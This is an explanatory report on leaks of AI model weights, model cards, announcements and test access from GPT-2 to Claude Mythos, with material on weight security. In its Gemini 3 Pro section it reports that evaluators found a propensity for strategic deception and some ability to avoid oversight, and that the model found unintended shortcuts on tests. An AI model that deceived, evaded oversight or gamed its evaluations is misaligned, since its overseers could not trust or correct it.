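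Critics of GPT-2's staged release argued that delay protects people only if a model is hard to replicate, and that models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI agreed that release could help defenders but replied that it also enables misuse and that detectors can fail.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also built a copy. He planned to publish it but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. *Pretrained AI Models* (2019) notes that he was concerned about the norms he would set for later releases. His decision did not affect what people could download, because someone else published a copy.

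During the last three months of OpenAI's delay, therefore, anyone could already get a close copy of the model it was withholding. The first six months were more useful because they gave researchers time to study the larger versions before the public had anything like them. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2. Replicating a frontier model now costs far more than $50,000, so copies take longer to appear, but that expense offers no protection if someone passes on the original file.

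### Four leaks

Stable Diffusion turns written descriptions into images and can run on a home computer with a good graphics card. In August 2022 its developer, Stability AI, was running the model for more than 10,000 testers and giving the weights to approved researchers. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* promised a public release "soon", but the weights reached the anonymous forum 4chan first. Solaiman dates the leak to 12 days after hosted access began, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates it to 17 August, five days before the public release. The file probably came from someone with researcher access, since the testers only sent requests to a server.

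The public version came with a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a classifier that removed unwanted images. But users could readily adjust the classifier, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. The official weights had also received only a little more training than the researchers' copy. 4chan users reportedly used the leaked model to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities, but they could have done the same with the official model a few days later.

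Meta planned to restrict access to the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. From 24 February 2023, researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. About a week later, a 4chan user posted a link to the full set on BitTorrent, a network in which users copy files directly from one another. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

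Meta did not deny the leak. It said some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that its strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. It sent takedown requests to websites hosting copies, and Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research.

People quickly got LLaMA running on ordinary equipment. *Runaway LLaMA* describes how the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook, while someone else fitted the largest version onto a single data-centre chip. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, turned LLaMA into a chatbot that users prompted into producing hate speech, though he said he had obtained his copy legitimately. Researchers at Stanford University trained Alpaca, an instruction-following version, and withheld its weights while they talked to Meta. University researchers could apply to Meta for LLaMA, so Alpaca is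 weak evidence of the leak's effect. *Runaway LLaMA* also points to the perverse result that conscientious researchers would obey the licence while bad actors would ignore it.

The next leak came on about 28 January 2024, when someone calling themselves "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. Early testers found the model close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. The Decoder reported that they also found it at least as good in most tests as the best model that the French company Mistral had released openly. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. According to VentureBeat, Mensch described it as an old model that Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers.

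The leaked copy was compressed to need less memory and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps an owner recognise its model. Outsiders soon produced an uncompressed version and discussed training it further. Mensch did not demand removal of the leaked copy, but commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution".

By then Meta was publishing its Llama models openly, and in July 2024 the largest of them, Llama 3.1 405B, leaked about a day early. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* attributed the leak to an accident with a Hugging Face repository of almost 820 gigabytes. The repository disappeared, but 4chan users were already sharing the model. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* described early benchmark results that led people to compare the model with OpenAI's GPT-4o before Meta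 had announced it. Meta released the model on 23 July. It was the strongest of the four leaked models and ranked second among those the research group Epoch AI tracked at the time. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* now places it 169th of 248.

| Leaked model | Date of leak | Next planned step | Remaining preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 17 August 2022 | Public release "soon" | About five days, if the leak did not change the date |
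| LLaMA | Early March 2023 | None announced | No planned date to count to |
| miqu | About 28 January 2024 | None announced | No planned date to count to |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22 July 2024 | Public release on 23 July | About one day |

Stable Diffusion and Llama 3.1 leaked days before their open release, so the leaks mostly just gave people the models slightly early. LLaMA's leak changed more, although the formula gives no number for it. Meta had set no date for opening the model to everyone, and the leak permanently removed the limit on who could have it.

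None of the developers could reverse the leaks. Meta's requests took down a copy on GitHub, but people could still get LLaMA from one another. When a Hugging Face user suggested removing miqu out of respect for Mistral, another promised to upload it again and a third was already sharing it by torrent. The thread, *Ethical issue(s)*, ended with miqu still online. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) notes that deliberate open release also has no "undo" function. A developer can publish a safer version later, but people who want to misuse the model have reason to keep the old one.

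### The senators' letter and the dispute over harm

On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of the subcommittee on technology and privacy, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They called LLaMA's spread predictable and said that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk beforehand (US Senate letter, 2023). They asked Meta to say by 15 June how many researchers had received the weights, how it had vetted the recipients, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers instead.

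To support their concern, the senators wrote that ChatGPT refuses to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, whereas LLaMA writes it. This shows that LLaMA had weaker safeguards, but not that fraud had increased. The actual misuse they listed was mild. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on Tinder, and Stanford had taken down its Alpaca chatbot after it gave false and troubling answers. They wrote only that uses in spam and cybercrime were easy to imagine. They also accepted that open models help researchers find and fix weaknesses, and that closed ones could entrench the largest companies.

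Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach", according to VentureBeat. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, called the senators' letter an example of the "politics of intimidation" in an interview excerpted in the institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. The letter did not make Meta more cautious about sharing models. Later that month, VentureBeat reported that Meta was preparing a version of LLaMA for commercial use, and Llama 2 followed in July.

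Nobody has shown that the LLaMA leak was necessary for Llama 2 to exist, though one person in the miqu discussion said it was. Meta had already released an earlier language model for download, and it defended sharing models with researchers before and after the leak. The leak may have shown Meta how much outside developers could do with its models, but Meta might have released Llama 2 openly anyway.

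The supporters of open release have the stronger argument about harm from models of this strength. Nobody has tied a catastrophe to any of the four leaks, and the research that followed was fast and cheap. *Runaway LLaMA* said in 2023 that open language models had so far done significantly more good than harm. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to withhold some future models, but they largely agreed about the models released so far. They thought the models of 2023 were probably not capable enough to pose the most extreme risks.

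A catastrophe would be hard to miss, so its absence is real evidence. The lack of documented fraud is weaker evidence, because someone who runs LLaMA at home leaves no records with Meta, and people can rarely tell which model wrote a scam email. Image models did cause serious harm to individuals when people used Stable Diffusion to make deepfakes of celebrities.

This record also offers little evidence about the effects of a leak today, because the strongest models of 2026 can break into well-protected networks, whereas LLaMA could write a begging letter. The argument over openness continues. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, reported an open letter that summer on the importance of open-weight models, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) described how China has embraced them.

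### From gated downloads to hosted access

Meta first released LLaMA as a gated download, in which the developer chooses who gets the weights but cannot control the file afterwards. Solaiman had judged this method unreliable because researchers share files within their circles, though she thought it still slowed the spread. After 2023, gated downloads had little to offer either side of the debate over openness. Developers who wanted openness could drop the application forms, as Meta soon did. Those who wanted to release in stages could keep the weights and let people use the model over the internet, where they could still cut off access.

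This change began before the leaks and should not be credited to them. Solaiman's timeline of releases from 2018 to 2022 shows large companies closing or restricting their language models after GPT-2, before LLaMA existed. In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own servers. Seger and colleagues attributed such restrictions to worries about competition as well as misuse. The leaks gave developers who had already chosen hosted access a good reason to stay with it.

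People without approval may still get into a hosted model. Outsiders can also copy some of its abilities without the weights through distillation, which involves collecting the model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies said in September that six Chinese companies had done this with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

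### How well developers protect weights now

Keeping weights on a company's own servers prevents leaks like LLaMA's and miqu's, in which the developer had given the file to outsiders, but it also makes those servers a target. A 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND set out five security levels, which have become the usual scale for how well weights are protected. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, one at level 3 can stop organised criminals, and one at level 5 could plausibly stop the most capable governments even if they made the theft a top priority. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the report by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive was a co-author, lists 38 distinct ways to attack.

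Developers also wrote weight security into their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, requires stronger protection of the weights as models become more dangerous, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar requirement. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its next level of protection to Claude Opus 4, which it said was aimed mainly at attackers without the resources of a state.

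One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which works because the files are so large. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy the 820 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B in under two hours. At ten megabits per second, it would take more than seven days, giving the security team a much better chance of noticing. The limit does not help against someone who carries the weights out on a disk.

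Security at the leading companies still falls well short of the top of RAND's scale. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relayed the newspaper's finding that both were at or just below level 3, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, put them below level 3. The rating came from two unnamed people, but it fits what Anthropic had said about its own protections in 2025 and an undated estimate by a speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security*, who placed most frontier developers between levels 2 and 3.

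Work on security level 5 consists mostly of standards and designs. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed purpose-built centres for running trained models, with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction at certain points. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo has called for a national effort to reach that level, partly because AI models will help less skilled attackers.

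Even if the weights were perfectly protected, a rival who learned the training methods could build a similar model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the five levels to cover such knowledge. It is harder to protect than weights because researchers carry it in their heads when they travel, work from home or talk to colleagues. Some of the protective measures might need government support and years of preparation.

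## Announcements, model cards and test access that came out early, 2022 to 2025

Even when a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, preparing for launch involves partner companies writing announcements, staff uploading the model card, and testers receiving logins. Between 2022 and 2025, each of these gave outsiders an early look at a hosted model.

Test access tends to get out earlier in the schedule than documents do, because testers and partners need a working model while the developer is still finding out what is wrong with it. Announcements and model cards need results to report, so developers usually finish them late, when most of the testing is over. There are exceptions, such as the draft about Claude Mythos that became public weeks before launch in March 2026.

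### GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro

On 7 August 2025 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned code-sharing site, published its announcement of OpenAI's GPT-5 too early. A Reddit user spotted the post and GitHub deleted it, but an archived copy stayed online. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT-5 leaks, hinting at better math and coding abilities* (2025), the post named four versions of the model: a standard one, a cheaper "mini", a faster "nano" and a chat version for businesses. Digital Watch's *GitHub deleted post exposes OpenAI’s new GPT-5 features* adds that GitHub promised better reasoning and an ability to complete complex coding tasks with little instruction.

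Little of this was a surprise. OpenAI had already announced a livestream for 10 a.m. Pacific time that day, spelling "livestream" with a 5 in place of the "s". Two early testers had given Reuters their opinions of the model, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked on a podcast about trying an upcoming model.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 the same day as GitHub's mistaken post. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes 5,000 hours of red teaming with partners that included the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. A hundred testers would have needed 50 hours each, so OpenAI cannot have planned to do much of this work between GitHub's mistake and the livestream. GitHub's post also gave nobody access to the model before OpenAI launched it with safeguards against biological misuse.

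Google made a similar mistake on 18 November 2025, when it put the model card for Gemini 3 Pro at a public web address before the launch, then took it down. Someone saved a copy of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) while it was up, noting the time as 13:16 Central European Time and predicting that the official release would replace it within hours. Kellogg (2025), in *Gemini 3 model card leaked*, reported that the address no longer worked and copied out the scores. Google released the model the same day, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*.

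The card revealed benchmark scores and the name of an unannounced product, Google Antigravity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5%, compared with 26.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. BGR's *Gemini 3 Pro Benchmark Scores Leaked Before Launch* (2025) cautioned that the numbers were not official until Google published the final card.

In a Hacker News discussion titled *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), one commenter wrote that if the card's numbers were true, OpenAI was "probably done". Others pointed out that Google had compared Gemini with the standard GPT-5.1 on a test of command-line work. OpenAI's specialised coding version had scored 57.8% on that test, ahead of Gemini's 54.2%.

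### The leaked card and the evidence behind it

Google's safety framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds mitigations. It also sets lower "alert thresholds" to identify models that may be close to a critical level. Google reported in the leaked card that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any critical level but had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

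The current version of the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has the same findings and the same scores on five automated safety tests as the earlier version. Google has corrected small errors, reworded its description of the training data and added lines about Deep Think, a later feature, so some of the edits came after the launch.

One edit weakened a claim about harmful manipulation. In the leaked card, the model "did not near" the alert thresholds, whereas in the current one it "does not reach" them, which would also be true of a model just below a threshold. The edit probably does not reflect a new result, because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses both wordings. This longer report also gives much more of the evidence behind the card.

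| Area | In both versions of the card | Added in the framework report |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges and none of 13 more realistic ones | Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12; Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts on two; results on the 13 were preliminary |
| Manipulation | No significant gain over earlier models | The model used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a study with 610 people found no significant difference in their effect |
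| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accurate and occasionally usable information, but too little detail or novelty to help attackers significantly | Google ran its full tests on a similar earlier version and limited checks on the final one |
| Misalignment | The model solved 3 of 11 challenges on understanding its own situation and 1 of 4 on avoiding oversight | Outside evaluators found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances |

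The most important addition is that outside evaluators found the model willing to deceive. The card states that the model was poor at avoiding oversight but omits this finding. The final card omits it too, so the leak did not cause the omission. Google's experts thought the deception could affect users in rare situations but was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model lacked the necessary skills.

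Google had evidently decided to release the model before the card leaked. It reported running its full set of early-warning tests and judging the model acceptable to deploy, and the leaked file was a second version with the launch date in its title. Less than a day of preparation time therefore remained, and Google was probably waiting for the announcement rather than for test results.

The testing could still have been more thorough. Outside evaluators had worked on a similar earlier version, and Google used its own general capability tests to argue that the final version was not materially different. With more time, the evaluators could have repeated their work on the final version, but Google launched it on its own schedule a few hours after the leak.

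### Microsoft's GPT-4 trial in India

The earliest case came in 2022, when Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, tested an early version of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, on users in India, well before the model's launch. Microsoft ran the test without review by the joint Deployment Safety Board that the two companies had created in 2021. Microsoft described the board's job as reviewing models above agreed capability thresholds before their first release or use in a product.

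Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made the trial public in June 2024 in an interview with Roose (2024) for *The New York Times*. In the original article, which the NZ Herald also ran, Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After publication, Shaw confirmed that Bing had run "a small flight" (a trial with a limited group of users) that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but had approved it later.

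Shaw gave no dates or user numbers for the trial. It began in 2022, and Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot in February 2023, so some people in India had the early model at least a month before the launch. The trial was an access leak because the board had not yet approved it, although nobody broke in.

Some testers in India had bad experiences with Microsoft's chatbot, then called Sydney. On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta posted replies from it on Microsoft's support forum, including "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*) could not confirm that the replies were authentic but noted that they resembled those American users saw three months later. Semafor found another user asking Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely, and a support agent who seemed not to know what the bot was.

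These complaints are weak evidence of harm from the skipped review, because they don't identify the model that wrote the replies and Microsoft said it had been testing chat features based on earlier models in India since late 2020. They are stronger evidence that Microsoft missed user feedback. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing, said in February 2023 that there had been no negative feedback of this kind, then acknowledged that the team had missed some.

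Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that behaviour like Sydney's "would be impossible to discover in the lab". If so, a small public trial was a sensible way to look for it, but only if someone at Microsoft read what users reported. OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*. After the launch, Microsoft limited how many exchanges people could have with the chatbot.

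Kokotajlo had heard that the safety board learned of the trial from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and that it then did nothing to stop a wider rollout. Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the trial, according to a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's book in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. He also told them that the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4 when it had approved only one.

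The GPT-4 trial came up again in May 2026, when Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports her testimony that the company had become more focused on products. According to CryptoRank, Campbell thought the early GPT-4 posed no major risk but wanted safety processes that people followed reliably. CryptoRank also listed the trial among the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to briefly fire Altman in November 2023.

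The trial's best-documented effect was therefore on trust within OpenAI. Campbell's concern about precedent is reasonable, because a company that skips a review for a fairly harmless model has less reason to expect its partners to wait for a dangerous one.

### The Sora protest

OpenAI first showed Sora, a model that makes videos from written descriptions, in February 2024, and let some artists, designers and filmmakers try it before the public could. At about 8:30 a.m. Eastern time on 26 November, a group of these testers put up a Hugging Face page where anyone could use Sora, according to l33tdawg (2024), in *OpenAI is at war with its own Sora video testers*. The group had shared access to Sora's API, the interface that lets other software use the model (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*).

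Visitors could make clips of up to ten seconds. The group said OpenAI shut off access for every artist in the programme after three hours, and the page had stopped working by about noon. A few people posted their clips on social media. ForkLog quoted one who had asked for a teenager playing basketball and found the result "really not that good".

The testers called themselves "Sora PR Puppets". They complained that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion. They also felt pressure to speak well of Sora, and their open letter, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator (briefly) leaked in protest by early users*, called this pressure "art washing". More than 600 artists signed the letter, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024). The group said it did not oppose AI in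 art, only the way OpenAI was running the programme.

OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback or use Sora. It asked artists only to use the tool responsibly and keep confidential details private, The Decoder reported in *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). Both sides could be right, since a programme can be voluntary and still rely on unpaid work.

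OpenAI had chosen these testers and set rules for them, but its access limits failed because some of them no longer wanted to cooperate. Those testers were protesting to get publicity, so they made the leak easy to find. Solaiman had warned instead about people quietly sharing logins.

OpenAI released Sora to paying customers on 9 December, 13 days after the protest. If it had already planned that date, the short clips made over three hours probably did little to disrupt its remaining preparations. Suspending the whole programme may have disrupted them more, because OpenAI credited the artists with helping it decide which safeguards to work on first, and none of them could test anything until it restored their access.

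### Gemini 2.5 Pro without its model card

A planned launch can also come before the model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model so far, but by 9 April it had not published a model card. A spokesperson had told Nolan and Kahn a week earlier that the card was "forthcoming" and that Google had tested the model before release (*Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025).

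In July 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish a report on every major public release that went beyond the state of the art. The reports would cover tests for dangerous capabilities and the results of adversarial testing. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The wording that Nolan and Kahn quoted doesn't specify a number of days, so Google could describe a missing report as merely late.

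Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that companies that can't keep even these voluntary promises are "clearly releasing models too quickly". The missing model card alone does not prove that, since Google may have finished the tests and been slow to write them up. But outsiders had no way to check, and Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether government institutes in the UK or the US had tested the model.

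People who wanted to judge the risks were worse off with Gemini 2.5 Pro than with Gemini 3 Pro. The public used Gemini 2.5 Pro for over a week in the spring without a model card, whereas the November leak let people read Google's findings on Gemini 3 Pro a few hours before anyone could use it.

Other developers have also let a launch date put pressure on safety work. OpenAI released its research tool, Deep Research, weeks before publishing the tool's system card. An unnamed OpenAI representative acknowledged that the company had compressed the safety review of GPT-4o in 2024, although its spokesperson Lindsey Held said the launch "didn't cut corners". Neither case involved a leak.

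### Whether leaks hurry rivals

Leaks could also shorten safety testing at other companies, because a developer that sees a rival's scores or launch date might bring its own launch forward. This is a plausible inference, but none of the accounts of the GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Sora leaks reports that a competitor changed its plans in response.

The closest evidence concerns public launches. In an article carried by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, describes competition between AI companies as "a race to the bottom". According to the article, the release of ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment", and Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023, the same month that GPT-4 came out. This claim about ChatGPT's effect is an inference from timing, and it concerns rivals' reactions to a product that anyone could use.

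OpenAI released GPT-5.1 days before the model card for Google's Gemini 3 Pro leaked. Despite the close timing, OpenAI cannot have been responding to the card, because the card already included GPT-5.1's scores. It could have been responding to rumours, since BGR noted that Gemini 3 Pro had been appearing in leaks for several weeks, but nobody has produced evidence that it was.

Leaks on launch day also give rivals little time to respond. A competitor that saw the GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro details early gained a few hours, too little to finish a model and perhaps just enough to bring forward the announcement of a finished one. Weeks of warning could make a real difference. To show that a leak had hurried a rival, we would need that company's earlier schedule and a message or testimony from someone there saying the leak was why the schedule changed.

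## The Claude Mythos draft exposed in March 2026

On 26 March 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, where anyone could read it. Anthropic launched the model 12 days later as Claude Mythos Preview, so rivals, investors and defenders had far longer to react than the few hours they had after the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro leaks. In the draft, Anthropic warned that the model had serious cyberattack abilities. The leak gave nobody access to the model, so the case shows the effect of news of a dangerous capability alone.

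| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic opens an early version to its staff after a 24-hour alignment review |
| 13 March | Someone at Anthropic creates the draft announcement and makes the last edit |
| 26 March | Fortune alerts Anthropic, which restricts access to the files; Fortune publishes that night |
| 27 March | Cybersecurity shares fall |
| 31 March | Anthropic accidentally publishes the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code |
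| 7 April | Anthropic announces a limited release and publishes the system card |

### An open file store

Anthropic ran its website on an outside company's publishing system, which kept blog posts, images and documents in a single store. Uploaded files were public unless someone marked them private, which staff had apparently forgotten to do for some of them. Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve these files without logging in, even if the website did not display them. Alexandre Pauwels, a University of Cambridge security researcher whom Fortune asked to assess the material, counted nearly 3,000 unpublished files. Many were leftover banners and logos, but the store also held a PDF about a private retreat for European chief executives and an image whose title mentioned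 an employee's parental leave.

The draft was last edited on 13 March, so outsiders may have been able to read it for almost two weeks before Fortune's story, according to iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*. Anthropic removed the draft, but at first the publishing system still let outsiders read old versions of it. iter.ca's author discovered this while checking whether the leak was real, emailed Anthropic at 10 p.m. on 26 March, and got a reply nine minutes later. The company had closed the gap by the next morning.

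### The draft and Anthropic's reply

In the draft, Anthropic said it had finished training Mythos and called it "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". It also used the name Capybara for a new tier of models larger and more expensive than Opus, until then its top tier. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) quoted the company's claim that the model scored "dramatically higher" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, but gave no scores.

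The draft's strongest claims were about hacking. Anthropic wrote that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and expected a wave of models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. It planned to release the model first to a small group of early users and to give organisations "a head start in improving the robustness of their codebases". General release would have to wait, and the model was expensive to run. Anthropic also wanted to learn about near-term cyber risks that its own testing could not reveal, and to share the results with defenders.

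When Fortune asked about the draft, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the company was testing a general-purpose model with "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity". The spokesperson called the model a "step change" and said early-access customers were already trying it. The statements Fortune quoted included no launch date or test results, and they did not repeat the prediction that attackers would outpace defenders.

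Anthropic played down the exposure, describing the files as "early drafts of content considered for publication" that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. It blamed human error rather than any of its AI tools. Anthropic described the security damage fairly, but the document was more finished than "early drafts" suggests. It was already laid out as a web page with headings and a publication date, nobody had edited it for 13 days, and Anthropic kept its central idea, a head start for defenders, when it launched the model.

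### The Claude Code leak

Five days after Fortune's story, Anthropic made an unrelated mistake with its coding tool, Claude Code. It uploaded the tool's original source code to NPM, a public site for sharing software, instead of only the finished version. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, put the leak at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic again blamed human error and said no customer data or credentials were involved.

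The files contained the "harness", the software around the model that tells it how to use other tools and sets some of its guardrails, but no model weights. Nolan thought this leak could be more damaging to Anthropic than the draft, because a competitor could study the harness and improve its own product. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX, who had also found the Mythos draft, warned that details of Anthropic's internal systems might help skilled attackers get around safeguards. Paz found further signs in the code that Anthropic was preparing to launch Capybara.

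Anthropic sent copyright takedown notices that affected more than 8,000 code repositories, according to DPEX Network's *How Basic Oversights Exposed Anthropic's Secrets*. Like Meta's notices over LLaMA, these could not remove copies people had already downloaded. Aaron Turner, a security researcher quoted in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, argued that the leak had shortened the time adversaries would need to replicate America's advantage. That is plausible for coding tools, but Turner does not estimate the time saved in the quoted remarks. The source code could not have given a rival the Mythos abilities that worried Anthropic, because those came from the model.

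### Whether the leak changed the release

When the draft leaked, Anthropic had 12 days of planned preparation left if it already intended to launch on 7 April, or 26 days if it had intended to launch on 21 April and then hurried. The draft's publication date might show which plan it had, but Nolan did not report that date, and it could have been a placeholder.

The decision to start with a limited release clearly came before the leak. Anthropic had written it into the draft by 13 March, and customers were already testing the model when Fortune contacted the company. In its launch announcement on 7 April, Anthropic said that many partners had been using Mythos Preview "for several weeks", so their use must have begun before 26 March. The launch programme, Project Glasswing, made defenders the same offer as the draft, and both used the phrase "head start".

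Anthropic's reasons for keeping Mythos from the public also date from before the leak. In February, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher the company pays to look for ways its models could help hackers, tested Mythos. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*, which carries the opening of a Bloomberg report, describes Carlini as staggered by what the model could do. According to the notes for Bloomberg's April podcast, *An AI So Powerful Anthropic Kept It From the Public* (2026), Anthropic realised how powerful the model was and then moved to keep it from the public.

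The system card's section on the release decision does not mention the leak. Anthropic explained there that testing had shown the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. "Based on these findings", it chose a small number of partners and made defence the priority. A footnote adds that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's own account of this testing, that they had been most worried by Mythos's ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and then combine those into a complete one.

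A company has little reason to mention an embarrassing leak in a system card, so the omission is weak evidence. The draft is better evidence because Anthropic wrote it before the leak.

Part of the plan appeared to have changed by launch. The draft described the model as not yet ready for general release, but on 7 April Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It hoped to test better safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, and to release other models of the same class once those safeguards were in place. Anthropic may have hardened its position after the public reaction to the leak. It also had several more weeks of test results by then, which may have influenced the decision, or it may have been explaining the same plan more clearly.

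Glasswing was also much larger than the "small group" described in the draft. It launched with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days. Negotiating all this in 12 days would have been hard, particularly with companies that compete with one another, so much of the work had probably begun before the leak.

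The leak could still have moved the launch date by days or even a few weeks. cyberwarrior76, in *Project Glasswing & Claude Mythos Preview*, wrote that it "forced an accelerated transparency timeline", citing the official announcement that followed. But the order of events doesn't show that the leak sped up the announcement. Anthropic corrected the system card a day after publication, which may be a sign of haste. It fixed two model names, removed a quotation that had come from Opus 4.6, and updated its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research. But a document of more than 200 pages could easily contain such mistakes even if it wasn't rushed.

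No Anthropic employee or US official is known to have linked the launch date to the leak. Anthropic also seems to have kept to another plan that the leak exposed. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy*, described a May gathering in Oxfordshire where Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due to meet 50 heads of large European companies. This gathering closely resembles the retreat described in the leaked PDF.

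Safeguards for the general public were on a longer schedule. Anthropic released Fable 5, with its new classifiers, about two months after Mythos Preview. Even if the leak hurried the April launch, that launch didn't give the public access to the model before the safeguards were ready.

### The market reaction

Investors sold cybersecurity stocks the next day. By mid-afternoon in London on 27 March, CrowdStrike was down 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5%, Zscaler 5.6%, Netskope 6.3% and Tenable 8.3%, according to Sharecast News' *US cybersecurity stocks slide on leaked details of new Anthropic AI model* (2026). A fund that tracks the sector fell 4.5%, according to *Claude Mythos* on the personal blog solomonneas.dev.

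Traders had Anthropic's description of the model but almost no test evidence. Analysts at the bank Berenberg called the wider sell-off harsh. They expected incremental advances and noted that Claude could already help programmers find flaws in code they were writing. Helping programmers in this way is a different business from selling firewalls, which protect the systems where finished code runs. Berenberg estimated that about 1.2% of the market was most exposed to Claude's security tool.

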